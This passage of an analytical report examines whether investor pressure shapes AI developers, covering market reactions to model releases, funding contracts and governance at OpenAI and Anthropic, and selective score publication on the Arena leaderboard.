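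The revision also includes a test that doesn't assume release dates are random, which allows for one developer's launch prompting another's. The test keeps the dates fixed and shifts the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The p-value for the 17 releases rose to 0.03 in this test, which is still fairly strong evidence that bond investors respond to something about AI releases.

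### Why the fall in yields is hard to interpret

Economists usually expect good news about growth to raise yields. People who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now, so they lend only if they earn more. Andrews and Farboodi's economic model can be written roughly as

yield ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + δ − an allowance for uncertainty

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and δ is the yearly probability of an event after which bonds no longer matter to anyone.

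Either "doom", in which humanity dies out and nobody is left to collect the money, or "bliss", in which AI makes everything so abundant that nobody needs it, would have this effect. Lenders want a higher yield to make up for either possibility. A 1% chance of doom with a 2% chance of bliss gives the same δ as a 2% chance of doom with a 1% chance of bliss, so bond prices can't show which one investors consider more likely.

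In the 2023–24 sample, the average release lowered this part of the yield by about 0.208 percentage points. If growth expectations didn't change, investors must have lowered their yearly probability of doom or bliss by that amount. If that probability didn't change and γ is 2, they must have lowered expected growth by half as much, 0.104 points a year. A mixture of the two is also possible. Greater uncertainty would have affected long-term and short-term yields differently, and Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of such a difference.

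These changes are large. Over 15 releases, they add up to a drop of 3.1 percentage points in the yearly probability of doom or bliss, or about 1.6 points in yearly growth. The revised study's estimates per release are about half as large, at 0.098 and 0.049 points respectively. It would also be strange for investors to become more pessimistic about growth just when forecasters thought AI was progressing faster.

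The same fall in yields could reflect optimism. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth would raise the US government's tax revenue far more than its spending, making its debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. But if the debt had become safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper around releases, and Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in its price, which counts against this explanation. They also discuss the possibility that AI mainly enriches wealthy households, which save much of what they gain and so push yields down.

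Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, compares 30-year bond yields around the releases of 24 closed models and 23 *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. With all the releases combined, the effect was close to zero. The technology is similar in both groups, so investors may be reacting to who will profit from a model or how widely companies will use it. Yields may also have moved differently on the two sets of dates for reasons unrelated to AI.

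Björkegren also compared models with high and low scores on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and found no consistent difference in how bond yields moved. This is one of the few direct comparisons of market reactions by score, but it provides little evidence about rewards for developers. Government bond yields affect financing costs for everyone, including a developer's rivals. OpenAI's investors could care a great deal about its leaderboard position even if bond yields didn't respond to it.

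### Shares that rise and fall with AI use

Share prices bear more directly on the question because they depend on how particular companies perform. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and the shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, mostly moved around AI releases as they did around random dates. But an index can stay flat while some of its companies gain from AI and others lose.

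In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) looked for those winners and losers. They measured weekly growth in AI use with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. They then estimated how closely each company's share price had followed this growth over the previous 13 weeks, and sorted companies into five groups by this measure. They compared the most and least exposed groups around 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

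From the day of a release to five trading days later, the most exposed companies gained 1.7% more than the least exposed. Adjusting for other known patterns in share returns, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep rising, reduced the difference to 0.9%, and the evidence for it was weaker. The 36 releases by other providers in the study had less effect.

Some of the 1.7% gap around releases would probably have appeared without them. In weeks with no release by the five leading developers, the most exposed companies still gained 0.34% more than the least exposed, about a fifth of that gap.

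Part of the reaction also came before the release, and the gap grew to about 3.5% when measured from five days earlier. Investors often know something about a model before its launch. Prices on a prediction market for GPT-5's release date began to move four days beforehand, according to Björkegren, and information about the model's quality had been coming out for months. Outside testers had GPT-4.5 a week early. A study that measures from launch day therefore misses some of the effect, and could miss most of it when the model is widely expected.

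The companies in the most exposed group are not mainly AI developers. Borri and colleagues found the highest average exposure in retail, while the average for high-technology companies was close to zero. The highest-ranked company in the S&P 500 was AppLovin, which helps makers of mobile apps advertise. Investors seem to expect some businesses to profit from better AI. That would be a sensible response to useful models, and it doesn't show that investors reward developers for impressive scores.

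A launch can also lower the value of other companies. In February 2026, software shares fell after Anthropic launched tools for legal and other office work. Investors evidently thought the tools might take customers from existing software. Anthropic was still private, so it had no daily share price from which to measure how much investors thought it had gained.

### The release of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known market reaction to a model came a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that was cheap to train, on January 20, 2025. Nvidia's shares fell on January 27 as investors worried that developers might need fewer expensive chips. A news report cited by Björkegren put the loss in market value at a record $589 billion.

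A study that measured only the first few days would have missed the fall, while one that measured 15 trading days would have captured it along with the effects of a lot of unrelated news. The fall also shows that investors don't simply reward technical progress, since much of their worry was about how little the model had cost.

Li (2025), in *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch*, studied the same release with 152 AI-related shares listed in mainland China. Li used the market formula above, with an estimation window of 120 trading days that ended 20 days before the release. The choice of market index turned out to matter:

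| Period after the release | Cumulative abnormal return, CSI 300 index | Cumulative abnormal return, CSI 1000 index |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trading days | +5.9% | +1.1% |
| 15 trading days | +2.6% | +0.8% |
| 20 trading days | +3.6% | −4.2% |

The CSI 300 covers the largest companies and the CSI 1000 covers smaller ones. If most of the AI shares belong to smaller companies, the CSI 1000 may be the better comparison, and measured against it, the gain had become a loss by day 20. Li still considers the two sets of results consistent.

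The study also overstates the certainty of its results. It counts each company once for every day in the period, so 152 companies over 11 days become 1,672 observations, although each company has only one cumulative return. This gives a t-statistic of 15.2 for the 10-day result, and anything above about 2 usually counts as significant. Counting each company once would reduce it to roughly 4.6. Even that is too high, because the shares all responded to the same news and so were not independent tests of its effect.

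Li also reports that companies supplying computing power gained 28.7% over the 20 days, while those building AI applications lost 1.4%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall gain of 3.6%, because the 15 companies that did both kinds of work would then have had to lose about 27% on average. The study is reasonable evidence that Chinese investors noticed R1, but it doesn't reliably show how much they thought it was worth.

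### Separating a score from a launch

Developers usually publish benchmark scores on the day they launch a model. They may announce prices, new features and large customers at the same time, so a rise in the share price could be a response to any of these.

Synopticon's *Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026), an anonymous analysis published online, tried to study scores directly. It identified 392 occasions between February 2023 and March 2026 when a model set a new record on one of 46 benchmarks, and calculated abnormal returns from two days before each record to ten days after. Its summary is that markets don't care, but its own table shows statistically significant effects that differ in direction:

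| Company credited with the record | Records | Average cumulative abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (using Microsoft's shares) | 169 | −1.3% |
| Google | 64 | +2.4% |
| Meta | 6 | +11.3% |
| Microsoft | 4 | −2.0% |

The summary and the table are both unreliable because the analysis treats overlapping events as separate. OpenAI's 169 records each have a 13-day window, or about 2,200 days in total, but the period has only about 760 trading days, so the analysis counts the average day almost three times. Microsoft's four records appear to have exactly the same abnormal return, which suggests that one launch produced all four.

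A better study would look at scores published separately from a launch, such as an independent tester's result weeks later or a developer's correction of a score it had already announced. Researchers could also compare launches where models scored better than analysts expected with launches where they scored worse. Without such studies, there is fair evidence that investors respond to AI releases but very little that they respond to benchmark scores. The fall in AI shares after OpenAI's lower revenue figure in October 2026 is clearer evidence of a reaction to a single number, but not of a reaction to a benchmark score.

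### Little evidence about safety news

There is even less evidence on how markets react to safety news. None of these studies measures how share prices respond when a developer publishes a system card, strengthens its safety framework or delays a model for more testing. The closest case is the Bard error, but that was a factual mistake in an advertisement, and investors probably saw it as a sign that Google was falling behind, so it is weak evidence of how they would react to a dangerous capability.

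Market reactions to system cards are hard to isolate, partly because the cards usually appear on launch day with the other launch news. Accidents would be easier to study because companies don't choose when they happen. But the effect would have to be very large to show up in the share price of a company like Alphabet, which earns most of its money from other things.

Alphabet was worth about $1.35 trillion shortly before the Bard error. If its daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, as in the earlier example, its value moves by about $23 billion on an ordinary day for reasons unrelated to the overall market. Suppose a safety announcement changed the company's value by $5 billion, enough to matter to the people deciding whether to make the announcement. A researcher would need more than 80 similar announcements to detect the effect with reasonable confidence.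 A study that finds no reaction to safety news at a large company therefore can't show that investors are indifferent to such news.

Event studies do not yet support the claim that investors punish caution or the claim that they reward it. Executives may still believe one or the other and act on it.

### Developers with their own share price

Studying companies that do little except develop models would avoid much of this problem, but until recently such companies were private, and months could pass between valuations. In that time a developer might release several models, sign large contracts and multiply its revenue. Synopticon used Microsoft's shares to stand in for OpenAI, but their price also reflects Microsoft's much larger software business.

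Zhipu and MiniMax, the Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, are better suited to event studies because models are their main business and their share prices react to their own releases. These reactions are more direct evidence for the first link than anything from bonds or retailers, since the company that launches the model is the one whose value changes. Researchers would still need a careful comparison to tell whether investors were responding to a model's scores, its price or its likely sales.

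The two companies also have a short trading history. Li's design requires 120 trading days of data and then a 20-day gap before each release, so researchers could use it only for releases from about August 2026 onwards. They could include earlier releases by subtracting the market's return from the share's return, but that assumes a β of 1, which may be far from the true value for a newly listed AI company. Anthropic listed on November 19, so Li's design could cover its releases only from about June 2027.

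## What financing history and investment contracts show

Investors in a private developer can write what they want from the company into a contract. If a payment depends on the company doing something first, the company clearly has a financial incentive to do it. Showing that the incentive changed the company's behavior requires separate evidence, because the company might have done the same thing anyway. Outsiders also see few of these contracts in full, and know some of the most important terms only from news reports.

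### OpenAI's move away from nonprofit status

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit lab. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but a nonprofit has no shares to sell, so its backers could not expect a return. In 2019 it set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investment. OpenAI said, as quoted by TechCrunch, that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal form that let it raise more capital while still serving its mission.

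The result was a *capped-profit* company. OpenAI limited its first investors to 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap went to the nonprofit, which kept control. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and only members without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* reports that OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. It also cites a 2021 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the cap was by then in single digits.

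A cap on returns weakens a capital-market incentive because an investor who has reached it gains nothing from further growth. Suppose OpenAI's first investors bought in when the company was worth $3 billion. Ignoring later share issues, they would reach a cap of 100 times their investment at a valuation of $300 billion. OpenAI was worth that much by the spring of 2025, so reaching the cap had become a realistic possibility.

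### Money that depended on restructuring

By then investors were already asking OpenAI to remove it. In October 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion, and news outlets reported that investors could take their money back if it did not become a conventional for-profit company within two years. OpenAI did not publish the contract, so this term is known only from those reports.

A similar condition in the next round is better documented. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, committed up to $40 billion in its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) and planned to pass $10 billion of that to co-investors. CNBC, citing SoftBank's disclosure, reported that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. Missing the deadline could have cost OpenAI $20 billion, three times what it raised in the 2024 round.

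OpenAI met the deadline in October 2025, when it completed a *recapitalization* that replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% and Microsoft 27%. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on December 26, which brought its stake to about 11%, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Two months later SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion, and its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) mentioned only customary closing conditions.

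This is good evidence that investors influenced OpenAI's legal form. They were probably not the only reason for the change, since ordinary shares also make it easier to pay staff and list on an exchange. The change also left some restraints in place. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The Foundation still appoints the board, and under terms agreed with the two officials, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security.

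The recapitalization let owners gain more from a higher valuation, while the attorneys general tried to stop that gain from influencing safety decisions. None of these documents shows whether OpenAI tested its models differently afterwards.

### Payments linked to artificial general intelligence

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling any technology short of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), according to Fortune (2019). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's rights did not cover technology that OpenAI's board judged to be AGI.

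The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave both companies a financial interest in what would otherwise be a scientific judgment. OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early, because it would no longer have to share its best models, and Microsoft could gain from delay. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two had agreed the year before that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Neither company had published this definition. A profit test is easier to check than a judgment about ability, but it doesn't measure ability, since a model with hundreds of millions of subscribers could pass while a more capable one sold at a low price failed.

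Under new terms the companies announced with the recapitalization, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. These terms reduced both what OpenAI could gain by exaggerating its progress to Microsoft and its chance of succeeding.

The terms of Amazon's February 2026 investment in OpenAI reportedly also mention AGI. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, with $15 billion at the start and $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions. The announcement did not list them, but The Information reported that either a stock market listing or AGI would count. If so, more than a quarter of OpenAI's $122 billion funding round depended on one or the other, which gave the company an extra reason to list quickly. OpenAI has nonetheless put off its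 listing until 2027.

### Anthropic's pitch and its suppliers' terms

Anthropic's early fundraising relied on a forecast that the developers with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch them later. The company made this forecast in a pitch to investors for up to $5 billion over two years, which TechCrunch obtained in April 2023.

To an investor who believes this, second place is worth very little, and a developer that spends a few extra months on testing might lose everything. The pitch therefore gave investors a reason to fund faster development. It doesn't show that investors demanded speed, because Anthropic made the argument itself, and its leaders may have believed it regardless of who was funding the company.

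The forecast has not come true so far. In *Anthropic*, PitchBook analyst Rolfes (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a lead of 10.6 percentage points over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, in June 2026. But Rolfes also estimated that such leads have a half-life of six to 12 months, so only 2.7 to 5.3 points would remain after a year. Rolfes gives more weight to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because customers have built it into their own systems and would find it costly to replace. So at least one professional analyst considers benchmark scores when valuing a developer but doesn't expect a lead to last.

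The old argument now takes a new form. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company's central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

Anthropic's cloud and chip suppliers have made some of their money conditional too. *Anthropic's S-1* (Augment) puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, some of it dependent on milestones. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), drawing on the final prospectus, reports that the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips, and that Google had offered a further $20 billion, subject to conditions. It also reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it loans to help pay the rent on that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares at the listing.

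Google and AMD also bought shares when Anthropic listed, for $10 billion and $2.5 billion, and deducted these sums from what they had promised. Anthropic received this $12.5 billion without having to meet the original conditions, so in this respect the listing made it less dependent on its suppliers' approval. Zinner cautions that a supplier's contractual rights don't show that it has used them to pressure Anthropic.

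The publicly known investment conditions at both companies concern legal form, chip deliveries, a stock market listing and AGI. None rewards a benchmark score, an earlier release date or a more reassuring system card. Investors may care about these things without putting them in a contract, and unpublished terms may cover them. Still, the documents are much better evidence that investors shape how a developer organises itself than that they shape its models.

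### How Anthropic limits its shareholders' power

Anthropic has tried to protect itself from shareholder pressure in three ways. The first is its legal form as a *public benefit corporation*, which OpenAI's new company shares. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

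This protects directors who accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but it doesn't require them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance, so the public can't enforce it directly. In June Axios suggested that the status could lead some investors to pay less for the shares. The strong demand in November doesn't suggest a large discount, although there is no identical company without the public purpose to compare prices with.

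The other two defences are a trust that chooses most of the board and a special share that gives the founders a majority of the general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out the five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
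| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. A fund that owned every Class A share could not elect any directors as long as the founders agreed. Amazon and Google hold 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, by Zinner's account of the prospectus, but neither has a general vote.

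*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that selling more shares to the public does not reduce the founders' 50.1%. If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, the special share's votes are split in the same proportion as those of Class A shareholders, who then decide the matter. The special share also disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then split into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only about a third of it in any year.

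When Anthropic went public, holders of its voting preferred shares, the kind that venture investors buy, lost the right to elect one of the seven directors. Under earlier versions of the company's charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The founders' share now determines who fills the seats outside the trust's control.

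Founder control is also common among technology companies with no safety mission. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. The founders' share is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, though the trust is much more unusual.

### Two readings of the trust

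The trust has seats for five trustees, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. The trustees appoint their own successors, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or as the company reached fundraising milestones. Raising more money could therefore cause investors to lose control of the board sooner.

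One reassuring interpretation is that shareholders cannot take this power away. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* offers this reading of an earlier charter, under which the trust's shares last forever unless the trust itself converts them, and Anthropic cannot disempower the trust while those shares exist. In October 2026, the pseudonymous writer loops reached a similar view of the charter, finding no provision that let other shareholders override the trustees.

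The sceptical reading starts from the agreement that governs the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a legal analysis by John Morley and colleagues, who describe a "failsafe" that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. So even if the charter protects the trust's shares, shareholders could still change the trust that holds them. The agreement was still secret when the piece was written, so outsiders could not check how large the majority had to be or who counted towards it.

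Mowshowitz, writing after the prospectus came out, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, the sceptics are correct that the trustees' power is not absolute, but the people who can override them are mostly insiders. Public shareholders and cloud companies could not do so alone, so the trust would be a stronger defence against outside investors than against Anthropic's own management.

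A second doubt is whether the trustees would use their power to slow the company down. Mowshowitz regards the trust as a good body for governance but not for AI safety. Its four members in October were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. According to Popular AI, they have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they influence a release mainly by choosing the directors who oversee the people in charge of it.

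OpenAI's history suggests that a board can have formal control of a company and still be unable to exercise it. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors fired Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Fortune (2026) recounts that nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took Altman back. The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but it could not run the company without its staff.

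Money was one possible motive for the employees. News outlets reported that OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. But staff who were simply loyal to Altman, or who thought the board had behaved badly, would have made the same threat. Anthropic's employees also own shares, so its trustees could face similar resistance if they chose directors who delayed an important model.

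### Control and the share price

Founders' voting power protects them from being outvoted, but they still have reasons to care about the share price. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The shares they give away will also do more good if the price is higher when the charities sell them.

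In Stein's model, managers' incentives depend on how soon they or their company will sell shares, regardless of who holds the votes. A founder who can't lose a board election may still rush out an AI model before a planned share sale. Anthropic will probably need more capital eventually because of its computing commitments, and investors who can't vote can still refuse to buy its shares.

The founders say they are willing to resist this pressure. According to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026), their letter to investors keeps open the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if this helps competitors. The letter gives the example of a model that Anthropic first held back from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. This disclosure makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that they weren't warned. But the letter doesn't say when the founders would use this option,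 and the example dates from before the company had public shareholders.

Elon Musk has similar protection from shareholders at SpaceX, which owns xAI, but without a trust. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each Class B share carries ten votes and each Class A share one, and Musk controls most of the Class B votes. With that ratio, someone whose Class B shares make up just over a eleventh of all shares can outvote everyone else:

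10 × 1/11 = 10/11 of a vote per share, against 1 × 10/11 for the rest

The Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board on their own, so Musk can choose most of the directors even if he holds less than half of the combined vote.

Musk's power at SpaceX comes from shares that rise and fall in value, whereas Anthropic's Class F and Class T shares have no financial value. Musk can choose all of SpaceX's directors, while Anthropic's founders and trustees each choose only some of that company's directors. He can delay a model that shareholders want or release one that they consider reckless.

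Comparing the two companies can therefore help show whether shareholder votes are the main source of pressure. If they are, both companies should be able to publish unflattering scores and take their time over safety tests. If both behave like developers whose shareholders have real power, the pressure probably comes from elsewhere, such as customers, competitors or the founders' own wealth and ambition.

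### Developers under less investor pressure

The funding of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) suggests that investors do not always insist on benchmark scores or product launches. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, co-founded it in 2024. It raised about $3 billion over the next year with no product and no published benchmark results. In June 2026 Rolfes still listed it at a valuation of $32 billion with no revenue.

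Investors evidently don't always need scores. SSI's investors could rely on Sutskever's reputation, and they knew from the start that the company planned to avoid short-term commercial pressure. This fits Stein's account of young biotechnology companies, whose investors also looked beyond current results.

The SSI case is less informative about larger developers. OpenAI's round in March 2026 was about 40 times as large as everything SSI had raised by 2025, and few researchers have a reputation like Sutskever's. PitchBook gave SSI only 2.3 out of 10 for business quality, the lowest score of the five companies it compared. The $32 billion valuation comes from a round in April 2025, so it doesn't show whether investors have since lost patience.

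DeepSeek is a test of whether a developer without outside investors would behave differently. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023, and his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for its early work. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it had no venture investors or publicly traded shares.

DeepSeek still promoted R1 with benchmark scores, publishing charts that compared it with OpenAI's o1 and reporting 79.8% for R1 against 79.2% for o1 on a 2024 mathematics competition. It released the model without a detailed report on dangerous capabilities. Critics of investor pressure would expect much the same behavior, in both respects, from a company trying to raise money.

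DeepSeek may have wanted recognition, recruits and users, or the option to raise money later. It differed from its American rivals in giving away its model and describing its training methods in detail. A company preparing to sell shares might have kept more of this secret.

OpenAI's early years also show that a laboratory can seek impressive public results without capital-market incentives. As a nonprofit with no shareholders, it staged public matches of the video game Dota 2 against professional players in 2017 and 2018 to demonstrate its systems' progress. Once a laboratory needs billions of dollars from investors, however, those incentives could make it seek such results more often or put them ahead of safety work.

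## Leaderboard data and the choice of which scores to publish

Developers with and without outside investors advertise benchmark scores, as DeepSeek did with R1. They also choose which scores to leave out. Outsiders can see some of these choices in the records of public leaderboards, especially Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

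### How Arena turns votes into ratings

According to Contrary Research, a visitor to Arena types a question, receives answers from two models whose names are hidden, and then votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

Simply counting wins would be unfair, because a model that happens to meet weak opponents wins more often. Arena instead uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each AI model a strength π and assumes that

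probability that A beats B = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, even if some pairs of models were never compared directly. If A beats B in 60% of votes, A is 1.5 times as strong as B. If B also beats C in 60% of votes, A is 2.25 times as strong as C and should win about 69% of votes against it.

Arena converts these strengths into points, with a tenfold difference in strength worth 400 points. A model that leads a rival by 11 points should win about 52% of votes against it. A 50-point lead corresponds to 57%, and a 100-point lead to 64%. Several of the top models are often within a few points of each other, so a small advantage can decide which company gets to announce that it is first.

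### Private tests before release

Arena also lets developers test unreleased models under false names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied how developers used this option. They combined records of about two million votes with the leaderboard's history, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the live site in early 2025.

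"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private variants from Meta on Arena's main leaderboard in March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 private variants on the main leaderboard between January and March, the start-up Reka had one, and university laboratories had none. A developer could publish the score of the version it released and keep the other scores private.

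One of Google's Gemini models took first place on the leaderboard on November 14, 2024, and lost it to OpenAI on November 20. Google regained first place the next day with a second Gemini model. Singh and colleagues consider it unlikely that Google could have developed a better model in a week, so it was probably testing several at once.

Several members of the team work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared in fewer comparisons than rival models. Cohere therefore had something to gain from criticising the leaderboard, and the team acknowledges this in the paper. Arena disputed several of the findings in its published reply, but not the count of Meta's variants.

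### How much the best of many tries adds

Suppose a developer enters ten equally good variants and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the variant's true rating plus noise, because a different group of visitors would have voted differently. If σ is the standard deviation of that noise, a single score has a 6.7% chance of being more than 1.5σ too high. The chance that at least one of the ten scores is that far off is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%, so the published score is more than 1.5σ too high about half the time.

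| Equally good variants tested | Average error in the best score | Error if σ is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.0σ | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 22 points |

The first few extra variants help most. A developer that tries ten already gets about three quarters of the advantage it would get from 27.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the live leaderboard by entering the same image model twice under different names. One entry scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, or two standard deviations. Four other models ranked between them. The team also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

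Arena replied that the gap between the identical entries' scores is ordinary noise because their margins of error overlap. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes the higher score benefits from the noise.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues estimated it with a simulation. Their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. Arena objected that the original simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

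Most of this disagreement comes from the assumed spread. The arithmetic in the table implies a standard deviation of about 5 points for Arena's estimate, about 27 for a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, and about 65 for a gain of 100 points from 10. The live test with identical models supports a figure much closer to Arena's, at least for noise alone.

Variants also differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing the best one is deserved. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the noise in their scores has the same standard deviation. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 14 points (√(10² + 10²)), and the best of ten scores is about 22 points above the average variant. On average, half of that lead is real and half is luck. Arena regards the real half as a benefit because the tests help developers find their best models. But a developer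 that enters only one variant gets neither half, and "best" here means only that Arena's visitors prefer the model.

New votes gradually correct the error. If a variant's rating is 15 points too high after 3,000 test votes, another 3,000 fair votes reduce the error to about 7.5 points, and 27,000 reduce it to 1.5. Arena is right that the bias fades, but it is largest around the launch, when the company announces the model's rank. Arena planned to mark such scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A developer that tested exactly ten could publish a score that was 1.54σ too high on average, without the provisional label.

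Singh and colleagues say the testing policy was undisclosed and favoured a few companies. Arena replies that it published its rules in March 2024 and lets any developer enter as many variants as Arena has room for. It also says that in early 2025 it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Both accounts may be partly right, since smaller developers may not have realised that the rules allowed many variants. Arena has promised to state this explicitly.

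### Unequal access to users' questions

Each comparison also gives the developer a question from a real user, which can help it prepare for later questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On its busiest day, one model from OpenAI or Google could appear in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with a high of 3.3% for Reka.

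Arena objected that the study undercounted open models by leaving out open-weight ones such as Llama, and put their real share at 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues count open-weight models separately from 41 fully open-source models, which received 8.9%. Together the two groups received 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors better answers.

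Arena data is useful because some questions recur. Of those asked in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from Arena. The win rate against a model from Meta was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30%, and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed between 64.4% and 66.5%, so the Arena data didn't make the model better at everything.

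Arena points out that this experiment used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. The result is still reasonable evidence that the data helps with the kind of question Arena's visitors ask. Companies with popular models get more of that data, which may help them stay near the top of the leaderboard.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

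Meta released Llama 4 over the first weekend of April 2025. Its launch post, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for the mid-sized model, Maverick. That was above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

The post attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", but the downloadable model was a different one. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version ranked second, but fell to fifth when LMArena adjusted the ratings for the length and formatting of answers. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. By April 12, LMArena had tested the standard version, which ranked 32nd.

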